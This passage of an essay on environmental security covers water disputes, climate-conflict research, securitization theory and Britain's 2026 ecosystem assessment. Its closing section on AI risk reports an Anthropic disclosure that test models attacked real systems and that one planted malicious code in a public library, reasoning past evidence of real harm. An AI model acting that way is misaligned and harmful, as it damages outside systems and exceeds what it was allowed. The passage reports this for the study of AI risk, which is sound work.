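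However, a water treaty that is counted as cooperation can result from coercion. South Africa spent thirty years trying to persuade Lesotho to send it water from the smaller country's mountains. In 1986 it backed a successful coup there, and the two governments agreed on a water project within months. South Africa said it had acted because Lesotho sheltered guerrillas of the African National Congress. Homer-Dixon accepts that this was a key motive but thinks water was probably another.

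The war in Ukraine shows the limits of Deudney's point that vulnerable dams discourage war. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine blocked the canal that had supplied most of the peninsula's water. Russian troops blew up the barrier within days of the full invasion in February 2022, though water was at most a minor reason for the invasion. In June 2023 an explosion destroyed the Kakhovka dam, which Russian forces controlled. The flood drowned people on both banks of the Dnipro, and the reservoir that fed the same canal drained. Fear of losing a dam may stop a government from starting a war, but it is much weaker protection once the war has begun.

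### The Indus in 2025

For decades the Indus Waters Treaty was a favourite example of cooperation between enemies. India and Pakistan signed it in 1960 with the World Bank's help. It gives Pakistan most of the water of the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, and gives India the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej. The two countries kept to it through the wars of 1965 and 1971 and the fighting at Kargil in 1999.

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan stopped supporting terrorism. Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. In May the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and artillery.

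India said it was attacking militants in response to the killings, and it would very likely have done so without the treaty dispute, so this was not a war over water. India also could not have cut off the western rivers quickly, because it has too few reservoirs on them to hold back most of the flow. Its dams can still change the timing of the flow for a few days, which can hurt farmers at planting time.

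The suspension does count against Deudney's claim that sharing a river creates common interests that reinforce peace. The treaty had not made the two governments friends, and India was willing to use it to apply pressure. Turkey came close to doing the same in 1989, when its prime minister suggested holding back the Euphrates unless Syria restrained Kurdish guerrillas, though he later withdrew the threat, as Homer-Dixon recounts in *On the Threshold*. In both cases the upstream state's quarrel was about armed groups, and it used water to put pressure on its neighbour.

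Deudney's point about vulnerable dams held up better. During the fighting, Pakistan accused India of shelling part of its Neelum–Jhelum hydropower project. India denied this and warned Pakistan not to use the accusation to justify striking Indian dams. Both governments evidently understood how much they could lose. The danger may grow if India builds enough storage and canals to carry out its threat to cut off water.

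The Indus case also gives some support to Deudney's warning that security thinking could make environmental wars more likely. When engineers managed the river through a joint commission, they mostly disputed the design of dams. Once India made the Indus Waters Treaty conditional on Pakistan's conduct over terrorism, an argument about water could become a reason for war.

### Pollution and shifts in power

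Some countries might fight a neighbour that poisons their air or water. Deudney thought this would be rare, because the pollution usually harms people in the polluting country too, which gives the victims abroad allies there, and because some people in both countries profit from the polluting industry. He also doubted that states would use force against a large polluter that refused to join a treaty, though he admitted that there were no historical examples to judge by.

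Environmental damage could also change the balance of power, tempting stronger states to attack weakened neighbours, or weakened states to attack before they declined further. Deudney replied that economic and military power were no longer closely linked. West Germany and Japan had grown rich since 1945 without threatening anyone, and whole industries had moved between countries without causing wars. This is one of his weaker arguments, because China has since used its economic growth to build a much larger navy and nuclear arsenal, which shows that changes in wealth can still lead to changes in military power. But environmental damage had little to do with China's rise, and there has been no clear case since 1991 of a war caused by an environmental shift in power.

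### From scarcity to civil violence

Deudney discussed at greater length the possibility that environmental decline would make people poorer, cause unrest and bring aggressive governments to power. He answered that wealth comes mainly from saving and efficient production, which is how Japan became rich with few natural resources. He also thought people who are getting poorer may be less willing to pay for an army, and quoted the strategist Bernard Brodie: "The predisposing factors to military aggression are full bellies, not empty ones."

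That argument is reasonable for invasions, which need tanks, fuel and organization, but weak for civil wars, which people can start with rifles.

Homer-Dixon studied this kind of violence. From 1990 to 1993 he helped to lead a project in which thirty researchers from ten countries traced how environmental problems had contributed to particular conflicts. His model has four stages:

1. Scarcity grows because a renewable resource shrinks or deteriorates, because more people need it, or because a few people control most of it.
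2. These sources of scarcity make one another worse. Powerful groups may seize a resource as it becomes more valuable, which he calls resource capture. Poor people without good land may move to steep hillsides or forests and damage them, which is ecological marginalization.
3. Farm output falls, the economy declines, people leave their homes, and institutions such as local government weaken.
4. Ethnic groups clash as migrants arrive, or people who feel cheated rebel against the state.

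Homer-Dixon argued in *On the Threshold* that serious civil strife is likely when organized groups think the economic and political system is wholly unfair, see no peaceful way to change it, and believe the government is weak enough to overthrow. A drought alone creates none of these conditions, although it can make some worse.

The Senegal River valley is his clearest example of resource capture. In the 1970s, drought and the prospect of food shortages led governments to plan dams to expand irrigation. Land beside the river became more valuable before the dams were finished. Mauritania's ruling elite, mostly white Moors, rewrote the property laws so that black Mauritanians lost their rights to farm and graze there. In 1989 the killing of some Senegalese farmers set off ethnic violence that killed several hundred people in each country. Mauritania then expelled about 70,000 of its black citizens,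 and the two states nearly went to war.

Homer-Dixon concluded in 1994 that there was "little empirical support" for the idea that scarcity of renewable resources causes simple wars between states. He expected the violence to be "sub-national, persistent, and diffuse". His model and Deudney's argument about wars between states can therefore both be right.

The model still creates a problem for Deudney, because civil war is organized violence. If soil erosion helps cause a rebellion, the government facing the rebels has a national security problem even by his definition. The United States, whose policy he was discussing, is much less exposed to this risk. Civil wars can involve other states, as Syria's did when Iran, Russia, Turkey and the United States sent forces.

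Deudney's best answer would be that contributing to violence is too low a standard. Poverty and corrupt courts also contribute to civil wars, and a government that called all of them national security threats would be using the broad definition he criticized. The size of the environmental contribution therefore matters, and case studies like Homer-Dixon's cannot measure it.

### Objections to the case studies

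Homer-Dixon's team deliberately chose places that seemed to show a link between scarcity and violence. Marc Levy objected that this could not show what makes some places more violent than others. Studying only such cases could show how scarcity leads to violence, but not how often it does.

Barnett wanted researchers to study places where people faced similar pressures but did not fight. He thought researchers described hardship at length, then concluded that it led to violence without explaining why anyone chose to fight. He also objected to the assumption that people in poor countries turn to force when resources run short, which scholars rarely make about people in rich ones. In his view, such work presents the poor as a threat to the rich and draws attention away from how rich countries' trade and consumption contribute to environmental damage.

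The objection about peaceful cases is the most useful because it helps researchers decide what evidence to collect. Even if Barnett is right about whom the research serves, its findings could still be true. He also calls Homer-Dixon's approach a form of environmental determinism, which seems unfair because Homer-Dixon wrote that the causal links would not be tight or deterministic. Matthew complains that critics often simplify Homer-Dixon in this way and then treat him as representative of the whole field. But Matthew agrees that the field has paid too little attention to history, especially to how colonial powers fought over resources and left unequal societies behind.

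Homer-Dixon underestimated how well some poor countries would adapt. He argued that societies need "ingenuity", meaning new technologies and better institutions, and that scarcity might reduce its supply. One of his main cases was Bangladesh, where he thought land shortages were driving migrants into India and causing ethnic conflict. He cited a UN projection that its population would nearly double to 235 million by 2025. The actual figure was about 175 million because families became much smaller. Farmers had also roughly doubled the rice harvest since the early 1990s.

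### Measuring the effect of climate

Statistical studies can include peaceful places and years as well as violent ones. The best-known review is Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, which covered 60 studies. They excluded studies that simply compared hot countries with cool ones, because Nigeria and Norway differ in far more than temperature. The studies they used compare each place with itself at different times, generally with a version of this model:

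conflict = β × climate + a constant for each place + a constant for each period + error

The constant for each place accounts for lasting differences such as geography, and the constant for each period accounts for changes that affect every place, such as a world recession. The coefficient β then measures the change in conflict when a place has unusual weather.

They also left out results that held income constant. If heat ruins a harvest and poverty then leads to fighting, holding income constant would hide the process researchers are looking for.

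Their most quoted result is that conflict between groups rises by 14%. That is the median estimate for a change of one standard deviation towards warmer temperatures or more extreme rainfall, measured against each place's normal variation, not for each degree of warming. In the United States, according to Scientific American, one standard deviation is about 3°C for a given month, while in many tropical countries it is much smaller. The 14% is also a relative increase, so it would raise a country's 5% chance of civil conflict in a normal year to 5.7%.

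When Hsiang and colleagues gave more weight to more precise studies, the average fell to 11.1%. The middle half of their estimated distribution ran from 6% to 14%, and about a tenth of it was below zero, which would mean that unusual weather reduced conflict. "Conflict between groups" includes riots and land invasions as well as civil wars, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

Halvard Buhaug and colleagues soon disagreed. In 2014 they criticized the review's methods for choosing and combining studies, and concluded that the evidence was mixed and inconclusive. The original team has since enlarged its sample to 80 studies, according to World Commerce Review's *Climate change and conflict*. In *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, they and Joel Ferguson again found that extreme climate is associated with more conflict, but with smaller average effects than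 before. The effect is probably real, since it persisted in the larger sample.

### What the experts agreed on

In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues tried to settle the disagreement by interviewing eleven leading researchers, including Burke and Buhaug. Each interview lasted six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. They considered only organized armed conflict within countries.

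The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of conflict risk over the previous century. On average, they thought it had substantially increased the risk in about 5% of conflicts. They ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as much more important. Climate came low on their list of 16 causes, and they were more uncertain about its influence than about that of any other.

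The experts expected the danger to grow with warming. For societies at today's level of development, they put the chance that climate change would substantially increase conflict risk at 13% with about 2°C of warming and 26% with about 4°C. Individual estimates for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%. These are informed judgements, as nobody has data on conflict in a world 4°C warmer.

Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, criticizes the study for blurring the difference between climate and climate change. The experts' figures for the past include ordinary droughts and El Niño years. A drought that would have happened anyway is a natural hazard, so environmental degradation cannot account for all of the 3% to 20%.

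Many people blamed Syria's civil war partly on the drought of 2007 to 2010, which climate change had made more likely. *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change* (2025) uses an estimate from 17 studies that each standard deviation of persistent drought adds 3.54% to conflict risk. At that rate, a drought three standard deviations worse than normal would add about 11%, only part of it from human-caused warming. The government's violence against protesters explains far more of the war than the drought does.

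Researchers still disagree about how bad weather leads to fighting. Mach's experts had low confidence in every proposed mechanism. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025) reports strong evidence for an indirect effect, in which climate first damages livelihoods or weakens the state, and notes criticism of the idea that climate causes conflict directly. Ferguson, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa*, project that warming could trap African countries in a cycle in which violence and slow growth worsen each other. They attribute about 82% of the added conflict risk to this interaction. If they are right, Deudney was too quick to dismiss the danger from falling living standards, at least for civil wars.

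Wars have also become more common as the world has warmed. The Joint Research Centre's *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict*, a brief for the European Commission, counts 61 civil and interstate conflicts in 2024, the most on record. The two trends alone are weak evidence that warming causes war, since many other things changed over the same years. Most of the 61 conflicts were inside countries. None of these studies shows that environmental decline regularly causes states to attack one another.

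Mach's experts thought there was a 67% chance that large investments in reducing conflict could have lowered the climate-related risk in past conflicts. They put the chance at 57% for a world 4°C warmer. Their suggestions include crop insurance, cash payments after a bad harvest, better grain storage and clearer land rights, along with mediation and peacekeeping. A government could accept that drought contributes to civil war and still give most of this work to its agriculture ministry.

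## The reply that security itself changes

Deudney's warnings about armies, short-lived alarm and nationalism rest on the assumption that the word "security" brings the same habits wherever people use it. On that assumption, a government that calls soil erosion a security problem will look for an enemy, treat the matter as an emergency and turn to military means. Most supporters of environmental security replied that the environment deserved the label anyway, but the security scholar Maria Julia Trombetta questioned the assumption. She argued that governments change how they practise security when they treat the environment as a security matter.

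Wæver takes a serious argument for this assumption from Clausewitz. A government goes to war for political reasons, but once the fighting starts it has to follow the rules of war. If it lets its other aims interfere, it will fight badly and lose those aims too. Wæver thinks the same can happen when a government says that its survival is at stake in some other field. Survival then comes before every other question, because a state that doesn't survive can't decide anything else. This gives officials a reason to concentrate power and use every available resource against the threat, whatever it is. The speaker's motives make little difference, so an environmentalist who says "security" only to win money for forests may set off the same sequence as a general.

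Deudney made the point with a joke, which Wæver quotes, that taking war out of nationalism may be like taking sex out of rock and roll. The example works against him. The phrase "rock and roll" began as a euphemism for sex, but schools now teach the music to eight-year-olds and hardly anyone hears the old meaning.

### Trombetta's argument

In *Environmental security and climate change* (2008), Trombetta begins with the critics' fear that a wider security agenda will carry confrontation and emergency rule into areas of policy that had been free of both. She objects that the critics had not considered whether the new subjects might bring other ways of providing security with them. Her own argument has three steps:

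1. Environmental dangers call for prevention and management. No government can frighten a drought or defeat a rising sea, so officials have to ask how to make the danger less likely and how to limit the damage.
2. This work brings in new people and new tools. Security bodies take on different roles, and a ministry that used to ask generals about tanks may need to ask hydrologists about rivers.
3. Security practice itself changes. Governments handle some dangers as emergencies and others by routine prevention, and Trombetta thinks environmental claims are moving the line between the two.

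The third step needs much more evidence than the second. An army that starts building flood barriers has a new task and new tools, but its idea of security has changed only if the experience affects how it deals with danger more generally, perhaps by leading it to spend more on preventing wars and less on preparing to fight them.

The mayor who sought emergency powers over her town's water shows why the first step is plausible. She could have given the same warning but asked for money to mend leaking pipes, fit meters and connect the town to a second reservoir, so the warning alone does not determine the request. Trombetta (2010), in *Rethinking the securitization of the environment*, criticized the Copenhagen School's approach as narrow because it studies what people say about security apart from the setting in which they say it.

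*Climate change and the transformation of security* (2023) added to her evidence. Governments had been calling climate change a security issue for years, but, she wrote, the exceptional measures that the theory of securitization implies "have not materialized". In Britain, for example, the House of Commons declared an environment and climate emergency in May 2019. The following month the government amended an existing law, through the usual parliamentary procedure, to set a target of net zero emissions by 2050.

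Wæver had noticed the same problem in 2009, according to Floyd's *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* in E-International Relations. Wæver observed that people who called climate change a security threat mostly wanted a binding international treaty, which belongs to normal politics. Floyd agrees that the theory needs amending, but thinks it is too early to rule out exceptional measures. Most voters have not yet felt much of the damage, and a politician who imposed hardship on them over a future danger could easily lose the next election.

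Her caution weakens Trombetta's evidence. Governments still resorted to emergency rule during the COVID-19 pandemic. They may have responded more mildly to climate change because it is slow. If a city ran out of water or two major harvests failed together, they might behave just as Wæver's theory predicts.

### Four reformed versions

Several other scholars have tried to describe security without an enemy. Olaf Corry and Angela Oels focus mainly on how governments act, while writers on human security and ecological security focus more on whom or what governments protect.

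Corry published his argument in 2012 in *Millennium*, the journal that had carried Deudney's original paper. He thought scholars were using one concept for two activities: securitization, which deals with the direct causes of harm, and what he called "riskification", which deals with the conditions that make harm possible. Someone who plans to poison a town's reservoir is a direct cause, while leaking pipes and the town's dependence on a single reservoir are conditions. The police can catch the poisoner, but the town will have to maintain its pipes indefinitely. A government following the logic of risk therefore takes permanent precautions and tries to make whatever it is protecting sturdier. Corry thought most climate policy followed this logic, which would explain why the emergency measures never came.

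Also in 2012, Oels wrote that security bodies apply their existing methods to climate change and that methods from climate policy enter security work. She called this the "climatization" of the security field. The US Army's 2022 climate strategy fits her description well. Oels did not promise that the change would be an improvement, and an army can learn to use climate models while still protecting only itself.

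Human security treats people, wherever they live, as what must be protected. The United Nations Development Programme popularized the idea in 1994 with a list that included food, health and the environment. Human security relies mostly on the methods of good civilian government. Hough, who favours this version of security, argues that proper building regulations save far more people from earthquakes and floods than sending in troops afterwards. He also thinks slow emergencies need as many people as possible to take part, while governments usually leave political emergencies to a small elite and the security forces.

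One of Hough's examples shows how hard it is to change the older habit of focusing security on enemies. He writes that when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, much of the first batch of federal relief supplies was meant for responding to a terrorist chemical attack. The agency responsible had a mandate for both natural disasters and terrorism, but four years into the war on terror it had prepared mainly for terrorism.

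Matt McDonald's proposal is the furthest from national security. *Climate change and security* (McDonald, 2018) argues for protecting the resilience of ecosystems, meaning their ability to keep working under stress. He wants policy to serve those most exposed to damage from climate change, including people in poor countries, future generations and other species. None of these groups has much say in a rich country's national security decisions.

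| Version | Referent object | Means | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional national security | The state | Defence, deterrence, emergency powers | Armed forces and intelligence agencies |
| Corry's logic of risk | Anything valuable and vulnerable, such as a food supply | Precaution, early warning, permanent programmes | Planners, regulators and other officials |
| Oels's climatized security | Mostly the state, as before | Climate forecasts and adaptation added to ordinary security planning | Security bodies working with climate experts |
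| Human security | People, wherever they live | Safe housing, health care, aid, secure livelihoods | Governments, aid agencies and local communities |
| McDonald's ecological security | Ecosystems, and the people and species that depend on them | Cutting emissions, protecting and restoring ecosystems | Anyone with the power to help, especially rich states and large companies |

A government can combine some of these approaches. It might aim to protect people through Corry's logic of risk, for example by insuring poor farmers against drought. It is harder for a state to put its own food supply first and also protect people in poorer countries, because it may buy up grain in a bad year, which would leave less for them.

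### Floyd's moral test

Since there are several kinds of environmental security, the question is which ones are acceptable. The Copenhagen School regards securitization as nearly always bad because it shuts down democratic debate and can cause conflict. Floyd replies that securitization does not always cause conflict, and that suspending ordinary politics is always wrong only for someone who values democratic decision-making above everything else. She judges security policies by their consequences, above all for human well-being, which depends on a functioning natural environment.

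She therefore thinks environmental security is morally permissible only as human security, because only that version of the policy benefits people. She dismisses the national and ecological versions as untenable because each puts something other than people first. Similarly, she objected to the Clinton administration's policy because she thought it had mainly served the Pentagon.

She later turned the test into three conditions, all of which a securitization must meet:

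1. The threat endangers the survival of some actor or order, whether or not anyone has noticed.
2. The referent object deserves protection because it helps people to meet their needs.
3. The response fits the threat, which requires that it be in proportion to "the capabilities of the aggressor" and that the speaker be sincere.

She applied these conditions to climate change soon after the Security Council's second debate on it in 2011 and concluded that Western governments could not justify securitizing it, because it did not yet threaten their survival. She thought low-lying islands might be in a different position.

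The third condition of Floyd's test mentions an "aggressor", although she was writing about climate change, which has none, and trying to reform the idea of security. This is a small piece of evidence that the older idea of security is hard to get rid of. Her more recent work largely deals with the problem by allowing for threats that nobody intends or that no agent causes.

McDonald considers a rare frog in a remote forest worth protecting for its own sake, while Floyd would want to know whether its loss would eventually hurt people. But they would probably give the same advice about an ecosystem as large as the Amazon, because so many people depend on it.

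Her rejection of national security seems too sweeping, and it matters more in practice because national security is the version governments usually write down. If the Maldives disappears under the sea, its people lose their homes, laws and government together, so a policy that saves the state saves them too. Her second condition handles such cases better than her book does, because it lets a state qualify if it serves its people's needs.

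### Britain's assessment of ecosystem loss

The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems (accessible version)*, published in January 2026, contains material for all of these versions. It opens with the judgement, held with high confidence, that the degradation and collapse of ecosystems threaten the country's "national security and prosperity". The Joint Intelligence Organisation, a group inside the Cabinet Office, compiles such assessments, and a committee of senior officials then endorses them (Ares, Morter and Bolton, 2026, *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security*).

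The analysts looked for a "reasonable worst case", which the government says is not a prediction. They saw a "realistic possibility", which in the standard vocabulary of British intelligence means roughly 40 to 50%, that coral reefs in South East Asia and the northern forests of Russia and Canada will start to collapse from 2030, and tropical rainforests and mangroves from 2050. They had low confidence in these dates.

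They describe four stages through which this would harm Britain. First, ecosystems stop performing functions such as pollinating crops and regulating rivers. Harvests and fisheries then fail, and new diseases emerge. Next, people go hungry or lose their livelihoods. The last stage is migration, crime, terrorism and war. Britain imports 40% of its food, and the analysts thought that unless it made its food system much more resilient, it would be unlikely to keep its people securely fed if other states began competing for supplies.

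Every version of security in the table can find support somewhere in this text.

The list of critical ecosystems follows national security most closely. The analysts asked 81 experts which features of an ecosystem would matter most for Britain, then looked for regions with at least three of the five most popular. The scale of the impact got 70 votes, while the share of original species that survive got 29. Someone following McDonald would have drawn up a different list, probably including Madagascar, because most of its plants and animals live nowhere else, even though it has little effect on British food prices.

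The remedies fit Corry's logic of risk, since the analysts named no enemy and proposed no emergency powers. They wrote that protecting and restoring ecosystems is "easier, cheaper and more reliable" than depending on new food technology, and they advised Britain to make its supply chains sturdier. They also described a project in Malawi that strongly supports the case for human security. It planted over 20 million trees and restored 42,000 hectares of land, and the number of participants who needed humanitarian aid fell by 60%.

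These readings lead to different expectations about what the government would do next:

- If traditional national security prevails, it will plan in secret, tighten its borders, and compete with other countries for food.
- If Corry is right, it will build early-warning systems and start long-term programmes that have no obvious end.
- If Oels is right, defence and intelligence staff will add ecosystems to their routine planning, and ecologists will join security committees.
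- If human security prevails, it will spend more on protecting people who live near the threatened ecosystems, even where Britain gains little.
- If ecological security prevails, it will restrict British consumption that damages forests abroad, and protect ecosystems that have no bearing on Britain.

### What the government did next

The government initially kept the assessment secret. It released it only after a freedom of information request, and through the environment department, which *Ecological Security* describes as a backhanded way of publishing an intelligence report. A longer version apparently exists. At a hearing in May 2026, recorded in the Environmental Audit Committee's *National security assessment and COP-17* (2026), one MP cited press reports that the longer version discusses a possible nuclear incident over the shrinking Himalayan rivers. The committee had asked to read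 the full text in confidence but had not received it.

The secrecy did some harm, as Deudney would have expected. Georgina Chandler of the Zoological Society of London told the committee that outsiders could not easily judge whether the government was doing enough without details of the threat. Farmers, councils and food companies will have to do much of the adapting, and they cannot plan for a danger that officials have kept secret.

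But the intelligence analysts also considered worst cases, as security analysts routinely do and environmental officials had not. Laurie Laybourn, who runs a research group on climate risk, told the MPs that Britain's existing climate risk assessment does not cover the worst that climate change could do to the food supply. Lieutenant General Richard Nugee, who had written the Ministry of Defence's own climate report, thought governments were good at following trends but bad at understanding tipping points, after which they lose control of events. He believed that only the defence ministry had to deal with such loss of control every day, because it happens in war. This is a better argument for involving soldiers than most made in the 1990s, because it depends on a skill that soldiers have and environment ministries may lack.

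Nugee called the assessment "seminal" because intelligence analysts had produced it. But the nature minister, Mary Creagh, had described it as part of "routine cross-government resilience planning" in a written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Environment Protection* (2026). Asked what the government was doing about it, she listed climate finance, tree planting, peat restoration and support for farmers, all of which were already under way.

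In the summer, the defence ministry said it was building the assessment into its strategic planning, in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026). In June the government announced a taskforce on climate and nature security, jointly chaired by a climate minister and a security minister. The UK government's *UK launches first ever taskforce to strengthen climate security* (2026) names eight initial members. Nugee is the only general among them, and the others include a zoologist and an expert on energy markets. The taskforce will look for gaps in the country's preparations and make recommendations. Wright's *World first taskforce to protect communities from climate change* (2026) reports that it first met in October.

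The government also commissioned three years of research into indicators and early-warning systems for failing ecosystems, as Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Under Secretary of State for Nature* (2026) reports.

These events fit Oels's account best. Ecologists and security officials now work on the same committee and use some of each other's methods. The research programme is what Corry would expect, although a three-year contract is far from a permanent system. There is less sign of human or ecological security. Nobody has sent troops anywhere, but the government has taken few other measures so far.

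### Wæver's case that the word resists change

This record would not surprise Wæver, who wrote in 1995 that "security" has a history and a set of connotations "that it cannot escape". In his view, scholars and officials have built up a large body of thought and practice about the security of states but nothing comparable about the security of anyone else, so "individual security" and "global security" are not settled concepts. A reformer can begin from the everyday sense of being safe, but will then mean something different by "security" than the officials who have the power and the money.

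Wæver uses Cold War Europe to show what can happen when governments widen the concept of security. Western states worried mostly about Soviet armies, so their concept of security stayed military. Communist governments in Eastern Europe feared their own citizens and extended the concept to trade, foreign contacts and criticism of their human rights record, which gave them more reasons to suppress people. Western diplomats who wanted change tried to persuade those governments to see fewer things as threats, an approach Wæver sums up as "less security, more politics".

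The example shows that a wider agenda can be repressive, but not that it must be, since those governments also repressed people under many other headings. Wæver also accepts more change than his remark about history suggests. He writes that the field of security has evolved and that its link with the military has weakened, and he proposed a new referent object, "societal security", which concerns the survival of a group's identity. But he expects security to keep following the same sequence, in which someone identifies a threat and the state mounts a defence. He disagrees with Trombetta mainly about whether a government can give up that sequence and still be practising security.

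The British assessment partly supports Wæver's warning that security thinking locates threats outside the country and draws attention away from what people at home contribute. To show Britain's dependence on imports, the analysts noted that almost half of packaged products contain imported palm oil and that South American soy makes up 18% of animal feed. But farmers clear tropical forest to grow both crops, so the figures also show that British shoppers help to destroy the ecosystems on the list. Sarah Redicker, an environmental social scientist at the University of Exeter, told the MPs that Britain itself is the most environmentally depleted country in the G7.

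Redicker also said that when governments frame the environment as a security issue, the discussion "often boils down to border security". The assessment includes the claim that each 1% rise in food insecurity forces 1.9% more people to migrate. According to Redicker, the figure comes from a World Food Programme study of refugees fleeing conflict and cannot support general conclusions about biodiversity loss and migration. The analysts had adopted a familiar view of migration as a threat, and they were less careful with the evidence for it than with the evidence about forests.

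Probably the most serious difficulty for Trombetta's position is that governments already have security policies and agencies when a new security issue arises. European governments, for example, already police migration with patrols, databases and detention centres. If an environmentalist persuades them that drought will drive people north, they are likely to pass part of the problem to the agencies that run those systems. An environmentalist who wanted more money for irrigation may lead them to spend more on fences instead.

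### Whether it is still securitization

The lack of emergency measures also raises a problem of definition. If governments deal with climate change through ordinary laws and treaties, they have not securitized it by the Copenhagen School's definition, so their behaviour cannot show that securitization has changed.

Floyd solves this by accepting any change of behaviour that a government justifies by the threat, even if it breaks no rules. This fits what governments actually do, but almost any government that uses the label for long enough will qualify. A defence ministry that adds a paragraph about forests to its planning documents, for example, has changed its behaviour slightly and cited the threat.

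Corry's solution is better because it keeps both ideas under different names. A scholar can then say that a government handled a pandemic as an emergency and climate change as a risk, and can look for cases where it moved from one approach to the other. The distinction also makes Trombetta's claim easier to state. She needs to show that security bodies increasingly work by the logic of risk, but doesn't have to decide whether to call the result "securitization".

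Prevention can be coercive. Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster argued in 2007 that the war on terror was a way of governing through risk. Governments watched, detained and sometimes killed people because of what they might do in future, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to prevent a danger that turned out not to exist. A prevention programme may also last longer than an emergency, because nobody can say when it has succeeded. A reply to Deudney therefore has to show both that security has moved from emergency to prevention and that governments direct the prevention at pipes, crops and forests, not at people.

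### Changed practice or an empty label

Militarization could also be absent simply because the label had no effect. A government might call ecosystem loss a security threat but keep its existing policies and leave its security bodies unchanged. An observer who looked only for soldiers would find none and might conclude that security had become more peaceful.

Telling the two apart requires knowing what the government would have done without the label. The most useful evidence would be a security body taking preventive action that was not already planned and giving the threat as its reason. If plans do not change, the label had no effect. Deudney was right if policy moves towards borders, stockpiles and weapons, and Trombetta was right if it moves towards prevention, especially if the same bodies start to treat other dangers preventively too.

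British climate finance shows how this might work and why it is difficult. Creagh said that the government would spend £11.6 billion between 2021 and 2026, or about £2.3 billion a year. In a letter of July 2026, after the assessment, she promised £6 billion over three years, or £2 billion a year. This cut of about 14% before inflation seems to count against the hope that a security warning would bring in money.

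The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the letter also promised £6.7 billion of other public finance that would benefit the climate and nature. And in 2025 the government had decided to cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for defence, so climate finance fell by much less than the aid budget as a whole. The label may have protected climate finance, or ministers may have had other reasons to protect it. Treasury papers that recorded ministers' arguments would be better evidence than the totals.

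The cut in aid suggests how the government thinks about security. To make the country safer, it took money from a budget that pays for projects like the one in Malawi and gave it to the armed forces. It made the cut before the assessment came out, so the assessment can't have caused it, but the government has not reversed the decision since.

Two other tests will be easier to apply. Chandler found that the 2025 edition of Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious dangers, did not contain the word "ecosystem". If the next edition treats ecosystem collapse as a major risk and makes particular departments responsible for preventing it, the assessment will have changed how officials plan.

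The stronger test concerns palm oil and soy. In 2021 Parliament passed a law to make large companies check that such products did not come from illegally cleared land, but by May 2026 the government had still not brought in the detailed rules. Environmental reasons had not been enough to make officials act in those five years. If the taskforce now recommends the rules on security grounds and the government adopts them, it will be hard to argue that the security label is empty, or that it led Britain to blame foreigners for damage its own shoppers help to cause.

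## AI accidents and AI misuse

An AI system might look for a way around its safeguards even though nobody wants it to do harm, which pollution such as smoke cannot do. Criminals and hostile governments can also use AI to cause harm deliberately. Deudney's case against security methods may therefore hold for only some AI risks.

### Accident, misuse and rivalry

By 2019, most writers on the dangers of AI divided them into accidents and misuse. In an accident, the system behaves in a way that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, for example by faking a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought that both ideas drew attention only to the last step before the harm. They added a "structural" perspective, which asks what pressures made the harm likely. One such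 pressure is competition, and AI rivalry is the danger that states or companies create by competing for an advantage in AI, even when none of them wants the harm.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Nobody intended the death, so it was an accident, but rivalry helped cause it.

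The International AI Safety Report, which international experts write for governments, now uses slightly different categories. Its February 2026 edition divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists a possible loss of human control among the malfunctions. Malicious use and malfunctions match misuse and accident well. Systemic risks match rivalry less well, since they are broad social harms such as lost jobs, and an arms race has no obvious place among them.

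Some researchers dislike the word "accident" because it seems to excuse people. In an online discussion called *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant placed negligence between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's usage is more convenient because it separates intent from carelessness.

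### Models that left their tests

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' computers during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gave a fuller account in September. There were four incidents, involving four models. In each, Anthropic gave a model an invented scenario and told it to retrieve a secret from another machine, a standard way to measure hacking ability. Anthropic also told the model that it had no internet access, but because of a setup mistake it did, and it attacked real systems over many hours. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

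Anthropic at first said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had shown recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that it interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

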